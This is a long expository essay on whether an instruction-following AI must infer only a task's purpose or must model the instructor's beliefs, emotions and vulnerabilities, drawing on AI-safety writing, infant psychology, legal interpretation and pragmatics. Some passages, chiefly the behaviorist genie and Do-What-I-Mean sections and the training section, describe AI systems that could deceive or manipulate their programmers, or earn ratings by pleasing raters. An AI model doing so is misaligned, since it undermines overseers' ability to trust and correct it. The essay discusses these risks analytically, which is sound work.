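# Inferring a task's purpose versus modelling the person who set the task

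## What an instruction is for, and what can be known about the person who gave it

Any system that follows instructions, from a command line to an AI assistant, has to work out what each instruction is for. People leave most of that unsaid. They also mistype, misremember, and ask for things because they believe something false. Researchers in AI safety disagree about how much a system must know about a person to interpret their instructions despite this. The words and the situation may be enough, or the system may need a model of what the person believes, and perhaps of what they feel and how easily someone could mislead them.

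According to the entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, a programmer at the research centre Xerox PARC once typed `delete *$` to free some disk space. The text editor there named backup files by adding a dollar sign to the original name, so the command covered only backups. There were none, but Warren Teitelman had added a feature called DWIM ("Do What I Mean") to the command interpreter, which guessed the intended result of faulty input. DWIM reported that it had found no such files, interpreted the command as `delete *`, and began to erase the whole disk. The programmer lost about half a dozen files before he could stop it.

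The story is folklore and may have been embellished, but it shows the difference between a command's wording, its purpose and the state of mind behind it. The wording picked out files ending in a dollar sign. The purpose was to free up space without losing current work. The programmer wrongly believed that there were old backups on the disk. DWIM treated the lack of matching files as the result of a typing error, when his mistake was about what the disk contained. Teitelman had written the feature to correct his own typing errors, and it often handled other people's badly.

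### What a system might represent

The purpose of an instruction is the outcome it is there to bring about, as distinct from its literal meaning. This definition leaves open whether an instruction can have a purpose apart from what the instructor (the person who sets the task) had in mind, because that is disputed. Here, a false belief is one the instructor holds that the system has reason to think untrue.

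A system might represent at least four things about the instructor. The first is what he knows and believes about the task, such as that the disk holds backups and that a dollar sign marks them. The second is his wider beliefs, about politics, medicine or the quality of Teitelman's software. The third is his emotions, such as irritation at a full disk. The fourth is his vulnerabilities, the traits or states that make a person easier to influence against their own interests, such as loneliness, youth or gullibility.

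Psychologists study much of this as theory of mind, which *At the heart of human communication* defines as the capacity to attribute mental states to oneself and others. They test its parts separately. *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* sorts the abilities into seven categories: intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts, beliefs, and the understanding of non-literal communication. Vulnerability has no category of its own, and it is less a mental state than a fact about what would happen if someone put pressure on the person.

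Concepts that can be tested separately may still depend on each other. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* treats belief, desire, perception and emotion as parts of one explanatory network, and illustrates this with the widely used false-belief task. A character sees where an object is but doesn't see it being moved, and the participant has to infer where the character will look. To answer correctly, the participant combines what the character saw, what he therefore believes and what he wants. The same ingredients explain his surprise when he finds nothing there. If these concepts are connected in this way in people, a system that learns from people's writing may not pick up one without the others. This is only a conjecture about machines, but it bears on whether anyone could build a system that models a person's beliefs about the task and nothing else about them.

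A designer can build three kinds of system, which differ in how much they model the person who gave the instruction. Thin goal inference estimates the purpose from the words, the facts of the situation and general knowledge of tasks, and assumes that the instructor's beliefs match the facts. A limited instructor model also represents what the instructor knows or believes about the task, but nothing else about them. A full mind-model represents the instructor's beliefs, emotions, character and weaknesses, and can predict their reactions beyond the task.

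The deleted files show why it matters what a system assumes about a person's beliefs. One common way to find a purpose, inverse planning, is to ask which goal would have made the instruction a sensible choice. A programmer who knew that the disk held no backups would have had no reason to type `delete *$`. A system that assumes his beliefs are accurate therefore has to look for another goal that would explain the command, and it may settle on the one DWIM chose. If the system allows that he might be wrong about the disk, the command makes sense exactly as he typed it. A defender of thin inference could answer that hardly anyone wants to erase a whole disk, and that a system with that general knowledge would have reported that it found no matching files and stopped. The case doesn't require a full mind-model, which might also have predicted the programmer's fury, or whether he would have clicked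 "yes" without reading.

Companies that build AI assistants now ask for a mixture of these. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains an example similar to the Xerox story, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider underlying intent as well as literal wording, and to assume by default that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person. That default is close to thin goal inference, because it uses an average person's goals in place of the actual user's. But OpenAI also wants the assistant to allow for a user who has forgotten a "not" or misremembered something, and to ask before taking any step that could have serious consequences. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 update that clarifies, among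 other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the corresponding document from the AI company Anthropic, gives more attention to the person. Some of its guidance for the model Claude concerns the task. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, and a user with one bug to fix probably wants the whole program to work, in the programming language it already uses. Claude can infer all of that from general knowledge of writing and coding. But the guidance also covers the user's wellbeing. If a user says that their boss will fire them unless the code gets fixed, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it, which requires representing an emotion. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies acknowledge that their models do not always match it.

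### Where the question arose

The question came up earlier in AI safety, in writing about hypothetical systems much more capable than people. Much of this writing appeared on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level) that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope, and can ask its user questions along the way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own.

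A genie still has to understand its orders, and in the comments on that entry Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued over how much it must also understand the person giving them. Christiano did not see how a system could carry out instructions without being able to make similarly good predictions about the user. He saw little hope of formulating an order like "do no harm" without predicting what the user would describe as harm. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious system, built to keep its side effects small, might make a burrito on request even if it could not predict what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. He thought such a system was plausibly a lot easier to build than one with full and correct predictions about people.

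As a test case, Christiano then proposed taking any genie that behaves safely with human involvement and altering it to consult the human only occasionally and otherwise act on its prediction of what the human would have answered. He claimed that the altered version could fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if the original genie would have failed too. In a reply dated 31 December, Yudkowsky (2015) granted this only "so long as nothing goes wrong". He pointed out that a person who has not actually encountered the last 99 simulated questions may behave differently from one who has.

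Neither man had a system to test this on, and their examples favour their conclusions, because almost everyone agrees on what a burrito is but people disagree about what counts as harm. Perhaps some instructions require a prediction about the instructor and others do not, in which case the share that do matters more than whether such predictions are needed in principle.

### The behaviorist genie

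Yudkowsky's candidate for a system that knows little about people is the behaviorist genie, which Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines as an AI designed not to model minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The idea softened as he worked on it. A revision history on LessWrong, a discussion forum, shows that he first called it a "Butlerian genie", after the commandment "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind" in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and then a "mindblind genie". The final name likens the system to a follower of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, from the days when scientists gained no prestige by discussing people's inner lives. Like a Skinnerian, the genie is not blind to people, but its models of them are restricted.

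The restriction is meant to avoid several dangers that Arbital associates with advanced models of minds. A system with such models might deceive or manipulate its programmers. It might simulate a person in enough detail to create a conscious being, which it could then harm ("mindcrime" in the entry). It might also model distant hostile superintelligences, or find it easier to improve itself without limit. A behaviorist genie would avoid much of this and still understand the material world, perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology.

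Read strictly, the limit on modelling people might also keep the system from understanding its instructions. The Arbital entry says a working design might need a class of human models that are clearly not sapient, and a reliable way to tell whenever the system is trying to model a human, even indirectly through something that people have partly affected. Although the proposal is designed to keep the system from modelling people, it allows a possible exception for the programmers. The system may have a more sophisticated model of some of their intentions, though still not one good enough to manipulate them psychologically. The entry doesn't explain how to find the point at which a model is good enough to capture intentions but too poor for manipulation.

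Arbital still calls the restriction very severe, because it rules out obvious ways of identifying what people value, even when the system only needs to understand a command. In a comment under the entry, Christiano wrote that the concept wasn't worth attention while more urgent matters remained, and that he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine a system that its makers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He thought such a fault would mean something was deeply wrong, which would probably cause trouble one way or another.

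### The Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, a finer scale named after Teitelman's phrase, ranks systems on six levels by how much they rely on a model of what the user wants or believes. Its main example is an order to cure cancer.

At the lowest level, the system has no understanding of human intentions. Users have to vet every potential impact of its plans separately, and might need to veto a plan that removes the cancer but kills the patient. At the next level, "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike", the system has a background understanding of some human goals and of which parts of the world people care about. When told to cure cancer, it needs fewer rounds of questions to produce a plan that seals off any blood vessels cut in removing the tumour, because it has a general notion of human health and of users' usual preference for it. This understanding applies to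 nearly any user, so this level comes closest to thin goal inference.

The third level, "Do What You Know I Understood", is the first to include a model of human beliefs. The system compares what the humans expect to happen with what it expects itself, and reports the differences. The entry does not extend the cancer example to this level, but a doctor might, for instance, approve a treatment believing that it spares the kidneys. If the system expects kidney damage, it flags the discrepancy. To do this, it needs only a limited model of the doctor, covering what she believes about the treatment.

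The fourth level, "Do What I Know I Mean", adds an explicit psychological model that predicts how users behave and so carries information about their preferences. Such a system could build a model of human psychology from a large amount of online writing and guess that the user wants the cancer cured out of altruistic concern for the patient's health. The system two levels down already aimed at a healthy patient, so the new information is the motive. The motive often makes no difference to the plan, but a user who wanted the tumour mainly as a research specimen would prefer a different operation. A model of preferences is not yet a full mind-model, but a system that can predict behaviour already has much of what one requires, and Arbital lists easier deception of the programmers among the risks of moving to higher levels.

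On the fifth level, "Do What I Don't Know I Mean", the system extrapolates from its model of the user to notice when more knowledge might change the user's mind. For example, it might notice that a patient set on surgery has never heard of a gentler treatment. According to the entry, the system should warn the user rather than act on the predicted change of mind, unless people trust the model a great deal. The top level is extrapolated volition, where the system does what it thinks the user, or everyone, would have told it to do if they were as smart as the system.

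### Training and probes

Today's language models acquire most of their abilities in training, whereas a scale like this suggests a designer who picks a level and builds to it. Some of that training is outcome-based, meaning that it rewards a model for its result, such as a high rating or a passed test, regardless of how the model got it. A person or a program scores each answer the model produces, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If one version of a model earns its ratings by doing the task well and another earns the same ratings by guessing what will please the rater, we can't distinguish them by their scores alone.

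Researchers often study what a model represents by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. To find out whether a model represents that a writer is a child, for example, they run many texts by writers of known age through the model, train the probe on some of the activations and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it when composing an answer. Researchers can investigate whether it does by altering the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

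There are four main views on where inferring a goal ends and modelling a mind begins. Some people think a system can read the purpose from the instruction and the situation, so thin goal inference is enough. Their most direct opponents say an instruction has no purpose apart from the speaker's intention, so a system that infers the purpose is already modelling a mind. Others would accept a small model of what the instructor knows about the task, much as the behaviorist genie makes an exception for its programmers. A fourth group expects training to push a system past any such limit, whatever its designers intended, because knowledge of the person helps it score well. The four groups disagree about whether a goal is identifiable at all when the instructor may be mistaken, and how often the right reading depends on what the instructor believes. They also disagree about what existing models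 represent about the person asking, and what training on human approval has done to those models. On safety, they disagree about whether a system is safer knowing more or less about the person, and whether anyone can enforce a limit.

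## The view that the purpose can be read from the instruction and the situation

*Pro-social cognition*, a paper on how young children understand helping, compares three explanations an observer could give for why Max takes an umbrella. The first is that he takes it in order to stay dry, the second is that he wants to stay dry and believes it will help, and the third is that getting wet is unpleasant and an umbrella is a good way to prevent that. Only the second mentions Max's mind. Defenders of thin goal inference think a system can understand instructions without that kind of explanation. If someone says "bring an umbrella" on a wet morning, the words, the rain and general knowledge of umbrellas are enough to show what the instruction is for.

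Psychologists have worked out in some detail how this could be possible, and have tested the idea on infants too young to explain themselves.

### The teleological stance

Gergely and Csibra (2003) argue in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* that one-year-olds interpret actions by taking a "teleological stance". An infant relates three facts: what the agent does, the result, and the constraints of the situation, such as a wall in the way. The result counts as the goal if the action is the most efficient way to reach it under those constraints. All three are facts about the world as the infant sees it, so the infant doesn't have to represent anything in the agent's mind. Anyone who knows two of the facts can work out the third.

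In most of the experiments, researchers show infants a scene repeatedly until they lose interest, then change it and time how long they look. The researchers treat longer looking as a sign that the infants did not expect what they saw. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. Then they removed the rectangle. The infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped, now over empty space, than when it went in a straight line, even though they had never seen it do that. For a control group, the rectangle had always been behind the small circle, so the jump was never necessary. Those infants looked equally long at both endings. In *Goal attribution without agency cues*, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) found that infants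 of nine and 12 months attributed goals even to shapes that gave no sign of being alive or moving by themselves.

Infants can also infer a goal they have never seen reached. In an experiment that Csibra (2003) describes in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, a large ball followed a small one, which slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers. The large ball went round the barriers, and both balls moved out of view. The experimenters then uncovered the hidden part of the scene, where the small ball stopped. Twelve-month-olds looked longer if the large ball rolled past the small one than if it stopped alongside, as though they had understood the movement as a chase. Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, obtained a similar result. In another experiment Csibra describes, a screen hid the space that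 a ball jumped over, and when the screen went up, 12-month-olds looked longer if there was no obstacle behind it. The jump was their only reason to expect an obstacle, since it is physically possible for the space to be empty.

In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, a talk to robot builders, Gergely describes a study designed to rule out the possibility that infants simply expect things to take the shortest path. Twelve-month-olds watched a rectangle pass through the only gap in a wall, which was sometimes so narrow that the rectangle had to squeeze. In the test, the wall had two gaps, a narrow one on the direct route and a wider one further away. The infants looked longer when the rectangle squeezed through the narrow gap than when it made the detour, so they seem to have weighed effort as well as distance. A control group that had first seen the rectangle squeeze through when it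 could have gone round the wall showed the opposite pattern. One explanation Gergely offers is that these infants had credited the rectangle with a disposition to take the shortest path. Such a disposition would be a fact about the agent that the three-part scheme cannot represent.

The best-known experiment in this line of work is also the least reliable. An adult lit up a box by touching it with her forehead, and 14-month-olds were later given the box to play with. When the adult's hands had been free, nine of 13 infants copied the head touch. When she had been holding a blanket around herself with both hands, only three of 14 did. Gergely concludes that infants copy an odd method only when nothing in the adult's situation forced her to use it. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, repeated both conditions with much the same result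 (ten of 14 against four of 14). But in a further condition, the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up so that the infants got used to it. This time 11 of 15 copied the head touch, although her hands were just as busy. Beisert and colleagues conclude that the strange sight of the blanket had distracted the infants in the original study. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* also found no sign of rational inference in imitation.

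The looking-time experiments don't depend on imitation, and several include controls for simpler explanations. But *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes what makes infants look longer as still hotly debated.

### Whether the infants are reading minds

Even if infants infer goals, they might do it by attributing mental states. An infant could think that the small circle wants to reach the large one and believes the rectangle is solid. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) concede that they cannot rule this out. They reply that it would be redundant, because attributing a desire for contact and a belief that the rectangle is solid yields the same predictions as using the goal of contact and the solid rectangle itself, but takes more computation.

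They also proposed a test involving autistic children, who have particular difficulty attributing beliefs. If goal attribution were only an abbreviated form of mind-reading, these children should have trouble attributing goals as well. Csibra later cited two studies in which people with autism attributed goals to animated shapes just as typically developing children did. This supports the idea that the two abilities are separate, at least in people.

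Csibra and Gergely later accepted, in the chapter *Teleological understanding of actions*, evidence that seven-month-old infants already represent other people's beliefs. Some of the evidence they cite for children in the second year has weakened. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tested 160 two-year-olds with the original materials and found no sign that the children anticipated what the agent would do, even though two of the original authors, including Csibra, took part.

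For a system that follows instructions, whether the three facts give the right answer without any reference to mental states matters more than how infants think. In the chapter, Csibra and Gergely make the strong claim that even adults do not normally appeal to mental states to explain or predict what others do, and do so only when they have reason to think someone's beliefs depart from the facts. Their 1998 paper compares this to complex numbers. Mathematicians introduced imaginary numbers so that every real number would have a square root, but nobody doing ordinary sums treats each real number as a complex one whose imaginary part is zero. Likewise, an observer who can attribute beliefs needn't do so when the beliefs are true. Adults sometimes ignore what a speaker knows even when it matters, which is some evidence that they usually manage without considering it.

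### From jumping circles to words

The circle's jump brings it directly to its goal, but someone who gives an instruction such as "shut the window" relies on a listener to understand. Csibra treats communication separately, arguing that infants interpret looking and pointing as being about objects, again without working out what is in the other person's mind. Infants of 12 months will even follow the "gaze" of a non-human object if it has responded to their own movements and sounds. A child could learn a word by linking it to whatever the speaker is looking at. But Csibra accepts that from about 18 months, when children learn words quickly, understanding what the speaker means to refer to plays an important role. His evidence for communication without mind-reading therefore covers gaze, pointing and simple naming, and most instructions to an AI assistant are much more complicated.

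Another gap in the teleological stance is that an action can be efficient without being worth doing. Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018), in *The practical other*, also hold that people usually explain actions by facts, but they include facts about what is good and criticise Csibra and Gergely for leaving values out. For example, someone goes to the cafeteria because it has food and because eating would be good for her. These reasons are public, so an observer who learns them can see why she should go, and may have a reason to fetch the food for her. The omission of values matters when interpreting instructions, because erasing every file is an efficient way to free disk space, and only knowledge of what people generally value rules it out. Perner and colleagues add that some of the relevant facts are mental, since part of what makes eating good is that it ends an unpleasant feeling of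 hunger.

### A procedure for thin goal inference

Inferring a goal from an action is what Csibra and Gergely, in *'Obsessed with goals'*, call an inverse problem. Many goals could have produced the same action, so the observer can't choose between them without further assumptions. Probability theory offers a way to state the assumptions and combine them. The system lists the goals an instruction might serve and weights each by how common it is in situations of this kind. It then scores how well each goal explains the words, multiplies the score by the weight, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In symbols,

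P(g | u, s) ∝ P(u | g, s) P(g | s)

where g is a candidate goal, u is the utterance (the words of the instruction) and s is the situation. P(g | s), the prior, is the probability of the goal given the situation, before the system takes account of the words. P(u | g, s), the likelihood, is the probability that someone with that goal in that situation would use those words. P(g | u, s), the posterior, is the probability of the goal once the system has considered both. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the rescaling turns the proportion into a probability.

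The formula has no term for the instructor's beliefs. A system could estimate both terms on the right-hand side from records of what people in general ask for and how they phrase it.

Suppose an office assistant receives the message "Book a table for eight", which could mean eight o'clock or eight people. Suppose also that in this office such messages mean eight o'clock 70 per cent of the time and eight people 30 per cent of the time, and that the wording fits both equally well. The calendar shows seven visitors due that evening, who would make eight with the person asking. Suppose such an entry is ten times as likely on evenings when someone wants a table for eight people as on evenings when someone wants one at eight o'clock. The weights are then 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for eight o'clock and 0.3 × 10 = 3 for eight people. Dividing each by their sum, 3.7, gives about 0.19 and 0.81. The calendar is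 part of s, so it raises the prior for eight people from 0.3 to about 0.81, and the words, which favour neither reading, leave it there. The assistant may still want to check, and in any case it has to ask what time to book.

It is unclear whether the calendar is evidence about the world or about the person. A defender of thin inference would say it is evidence about the world, because anyone can read the entry, and a temp who had never met the instructor would draw the same conclusion from it. The objection is that the visitors bear on what she meant only if she knows about them. If a colleague invited them at lunchtime and forgot to tell her, their visit did not affect what she meant, and the probability of eight people goes back to 0.3. The factor of ten therefore depends on assuming that she has read her calendar.

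Both sides are partly right, because the evidence is a fact about the world and its relevance depends on the person. Thin inference implicitly assumes that she knows everything relevant. If, given the message and the calendar, there is a 90 per cent chance that she knows of the visitors, the probability of eight people is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.76, compared with 0.81 under that assumption. The chance that she knows would have to drop below about 39 per cent before eight o'clock became the better reading. In an office where people look at their own calendars, a system that never considers whether the instructor knows will usually book the same table as one that does. This is probably the best argument for the thin view, though it has little force where the instructor is mistaken.

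Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, tested a model built on the same principles. In their simulated maze, a human and a robot cooperate so that the human can pick up one of four coloured gems. The human might say, "Can you pass me the blue key?" For each gem, the model computes the best joint plan and identifies the steps the human would need to mention, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door. A language model (a small version of GPT-3) then estimates how likely the human's sentence is, given those steps. The system multiplies this by an equal prior for each gem and by the probability of each move the pair then make. To keep the calculation manageable, Ying and colleagues treat the human and the robot as a single agent with a single goal, which avoids representing either partner's beliefs.

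They showed 20 such episodes to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instructions, and asked which gems the pair were probably after. The model's estimates correlated with people's judgments at 0.96, and the inferences reached the right gem faster with instructions than with actions alone. But the setting suits the method, because there are only four possible goals and the planner assumes that both partners act on the true layout of the maze. A critic could add that a single agent with a goal and a plan is still a sort of mind, though a very simple one.

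### Reasonable lawmakers

Judges have long had to find the purpose of instructions whose authors they can't question. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks advised courts in *The Legal Process*, teaching materials they circulated at Harvard Law School in 1958, to treat a legislature as a group of reasonable people with reasonable aims unless this was plainly untrue. A judge deciding whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers an ambulance would then ask what such a ban could sensibly be for, without needing to know what any legislator was thinking. OpenAI's default of assuming an average, reasonable user is similar.

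Max Radin, an American legal scholar, argued in 1930 that there is usually no single legislative intention behind a statute to find. Two or three people draft a bill, others vote against it, and those who vote for it may have different ideas of what it will do. Several hundred legislators are very unlikely to have had the same case in mind. If statutes still have purposes, a purpose can exist without matching any one person's intention.

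James Landis, another legal scholar, answered Radin the same year. He argued that members who vote for a bill on the strength of a committee's report adopt the committee's explanation as their own, so there is an intention and a written record of it. An intentionalist could also say that Hart and Sacks still rely on a view of someone's mind, because a judge who asks what reasonable lawmakers would have been aiming at is attributing an aim to someone, even though that person is imaginary.

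The legal parallel gives the thin view only limited support. Radin's argument depends on there being many authors, but most instructions to an assistant come from one person, who has an intention and whom the assistant can ask. Judges also have a reason to prefer public purposes, because citizens have to be able to tell what the law requires without knowing what went on in the legislature. An assistant may not have that reason. The parallel fits better where several people at a company write standing instructions for an assistant that serves thousands of customers. A particular sentence may then have no single intention behind it, and it may be most useful to ask what a sensible business would want from it.

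### Where goal attribution stops

*From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (Uchiyama, 2026), a short theoretical paper, sorts the ways of working out other people's goals into four kinds. They differ in whether the observer works from the actual facts or imagines how they might be different, and in whether it chooses among goals it already knows or has to go beyond them.

| | Goals the observer already knows | Goals outside what the observer knows |
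|---|---|---|
| **Works from the facts as they are** | Goal attribution | Imitation |
| **Imagines how things might be otherwise** | Theory of mind | Theory of environment |

The infant experiments test goal attribution. According to Uchiyama, goal attribution fails when an agent acts on a false belief, because no goal makes the action sensible given the facts. The observer then needs theory of mind, the ability to imagine the world as the agent believes it to be. Csibra and Gergely made the same distinction in 1998 and added pretence as another case in which the facts don't explain the action. The programmer at Xerox PARC was wrong about his backups, so understanding his action requires theory of mind.

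In the same paper, Csibra and Gergely pointed out that an observer who reasons only about goals and constraints can change what someone does only by physical means, such as putting an obstacle in the way. An observer who attributes beliefs and desires can also try to change those, by informing, promising or pleading. Anyone who worries about AI systems manipulating people may see this as a reason to limit a system to reasoning about goals and constraints.

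Uchiyama's fourth kind, theory of environment, deals with a different failure of understanding. Someone who has never heard of a postal service watches a woman push an envelope into a metal box. He doesn't know that letters put in such boxes get delivered, so guessing what she wants or believes won't help. But he can learn from his confusion if he takes it as a hint that the box does something he doesn't know about. Many instructions are like this. A system that has never encountered version control software won't learn what "rebase the branch" is for by studying the person who said it. If such misunderstandings are common, better knowledge of tasks may improve a system's interpretations more than better knowledge of people would.

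But Uchiyama suggests that theory of environment and theory of mind probably rely on the same computational machinery, since both involve imagining the world as different from how it appears. If so, it might be hard to design a system that can guess what an unfamiliar box does but can't imagine what a mistaken person believes. Uchiyama reports no experiment testing this, and the infant studies don't settle it because the infants never had to interpret the behaviour of someone with a mistaken belief.

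## The view that an instruction has no purpose apart from the speaker's intention

A parrot that squawks "bring an umbrella" on a wet morning produces the same words in the same weather as a person giving advice. A listener may find the sentence useful, but it has no purpose, because the parrot didn't mean anything by it. Many philosophers and linguists would say that the words and the rain are only evidence of a purpose, and that the purpose is what the speaker intended. If so, a system that works out what an instruction is for has attributed a mental state to someone, even if its designers don't describe it that way. People who accept this disagree about how much a listener has to know about a speaker to work out the intention.

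### Meaning something

The view goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1957 that to mean something is to intend to affect an audience by getting them to recognise that intention. In *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson illustrate this with a yawn. Peter wants to go out for the evening, but Mary is tired. If she yawns involuntarily, Peter can infer that she is tired, much as he could infer rain from clouds. If she exaggerates a yawn for him to see, she is communicating. The fake yawn is no evidence of tiredness, but it shows that she wants him to conclude that she is tired, and he can usually trust her.

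Harris (2019) applies the idea to requests in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*. To ask someone to fly to Stockholm is to intend that they form an intention to fly there, partly by letting them see that you intend this. The request succeeds as communication once they understand it, even if they refuse. If they accept your authority or want to please you, recognising your intention gives them a reason to go.

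One of Sperber and Wilson's examples shows how little of a speaker's purpose may be in the words. "Someone's forgotten to take out the rubbish" literally means only that an unnamed person forgot a chore. It doesn't identify the person or the rubbish, and it contains no request. But a mother who says it to her son beside a full bin is probably asking him to take the rubbish out. Grice thought a listener should be able to justify such a conclusion by an argument. The son could reason that his mother would have no cause to mention the rubbish unless she thought he should deal with it, that she knows he can work this out, and that she has done nothing to stop him thinking so. He could then conclude that she means him to take it out.

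A defender of thin goal inference could say that the full bin and the household's division of chores are public facts that lead to the same answer. But suppose the mother was only explaining the smell to a visitor, and the son misunderstood. Intentionalists, as Harris calls people who hold this view, can argue that the son must have been wrong about her intention, because the words and the bin are the same as before.

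### Comprehension as mind-reading

Sperber and Wilson argue that understanding an utterance is entirely mind-reading. They reject the view that listeners mostly decode, as bees decode a dance that gives the direction of nectar. Grammar is a code, but it leaves much of the speaker's meaning undetermined. Even if "now" refers by rule to the time of speaking, the listener still has to decide whether the speaker means this second or this week. People can also communicate without any code, as when a guest holds up a full glass to show that the host needn't open another bottle.

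They also cite evidence that the two abilities develop and fail together. Autism affects both mind-reading and non-verbal communication, and children's skill at working out what a word refers to correlates with their success on false-belief tasks. These correlations don't show which ability depends on the other. Moore (2020), in *The cultural evolution of mind-modelling*, argues that people constructed the uniquely human forms of theory of mind through language, and that children don't need these forms to learn to talk.

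Sperber and Wilson propose that people understand speech through a specialised mental mechanism, because they think ordinary mind-reading is not enough. An observer usually infers an intention by finding an effect that the agent could have foreseen and wanted. But the effect a speaker wants is for the listener to recognise her intention, so he would have to know the intention before he could identify the effect. There are also far more things a person might say than things she might do. The proposed mechanism relies on what they call relevance. An utterance is more relevant the more it improves the listener's knowledge or plans, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. By speaking, a person implies that her words are worth the listener's attention and as relevant as her abilities and preferences allow. The listener can therefore start with the interpretations that come to mind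 most easily and stop at the first that meets this expectation. The son needn't go through Grice's argument, because a request is the first interpretation that makes his mother's remark worth hearing.

This procedure produces a belief about the speaker's intention, but it may use little information about her, because it depends largely on what comes easily to the listener's own mind. Sperber and Wilson do, however, think people are good at predicting what others will notice, remember and infer. They expect children to be able to track another person's attention well before being able to track a false belief, though they report no test of this. If they are right, a listener could represent a speaker's attention without being able to represent her false beliefs.

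### A listener who reasons about a speaker

The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned Grice's idea into a calculation, now called the Rational Speech Acts model. Suppose an office assistant receives the message "Send the report". The instructor wants the assistant to send either the report alone or the report with its appendix, and the two are equally likely. She could also have written "Send the report and the appendix".

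The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who keeps every goal that fits the words:

L₀(g | u) ∝ T(u, g) P(g)

The goal g, the utterance u and the prior P(g) are as in the earlier formula for goal inference, and T(u, g) is 1 if the words fit the goal and 0 if they don't. "Send the report" fits both goals, because someone who wants both documents sent wants the report sent. The literal listener therefore gives each goal a probability of 0.5. The longer message fits only the second goal, so the listener gives that goal a probability of 1.

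Next comes a speaker who chooses her words for that listener:

S(u | g) ∝ exp(α [log L₀(g | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the effort of producing the utterance, and α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best option. If α is 1 and effort is ignored, she uses each message in proportion to the probability that the literal listener will infer her goal from it. A speaker who wants only the report always writes the short message. For a speaker who wants both documents, that probability is 0.5 for the short message and 1 for the long one, so she writes the short one a third of the time.

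The real listener then reasons backwards from the message to the speaker's goal:

L₁(g | u) ∝ S(u | g) P(g)

For "Send the report", the weights are 1 × 0.5 for the report alone and ⅓ × 0.5 for both documents. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give a probability of 0.75 that she wants only the report. The words fit both goals equally well, but if she had wanted the appendix, she would probably have mentioned it. If she is in a hurry and the extra effort halves the weight of the longer message, the probability falls to about 0.67.

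The last step has the same form as the basic formula for goal inference, but the likelihood comes from a model of how a speaker chooses words. A thin system could instead estimate the likelihood from records of what people with each goal wrote. With enough records of "Send the report", the two methods could give the same answer. The speaker model has an advantage when the assistant receives a phrase that nobody has used before.

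The Rational Speech Acts model represents the speaker's goal, her preference for less effort, her tendency to choose sensibly, and her expectation of how a literal listener would interpret each message. That expectation is a belief about another mind, but the literal listener doesn't think about the speaker, so the reasoning about other minds stops there. The basic version has no separate variable for the speaker's beliefs about the world, so it can't represent an instructor who has forgotten that the appendix exists. Later versions allow for a speaker with incomplete knowledge. None of the model's three equations includes her emotions, character or vulnerabilities.

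Ying and colleagues' maze model contains a rough version of the speaker step, but it treats the pair as one agent. The researchers noted that a complete model would treat the partners separately, and would also have to represent what each believed about the shared goal and how they came to believe it.

### Questions that rest on a mistake

The computer scientist Martha Pollack argued that a program sometimes has to represent the other person's beliefs. In *A Model of Plan Inference*, Pollack (1986) criticised dialogue systems that answered questions by inferring the asker's plan. A typical rule let a program infer that a person who wants some condition to hold also wants to perform an action that requires it. Pollack asked who was supposed to believe that the action requires the condition. If only the program believes it, the person may have a different plan, so the program needs some way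 of finding out whether the person believes it too. In practice, the program used the same set of facts about actions for both itself and the person.

Pollack's alternative treats a plan as a state of mind. To have a plan, a person must intend certain actions as a way to reach a goal and believe, perhaps falsely, that she can perform them and that they will work. In Pollack's main example, someone wants to stop Tom from reading their mail file and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty can read it. Tom is the system manager, and file permissions don't apply to system managers. A program that assumes the asker has all of its information cannot explain why they think the new setting would keep Tom out. If it only supplies the command, Tom can still read the mail.

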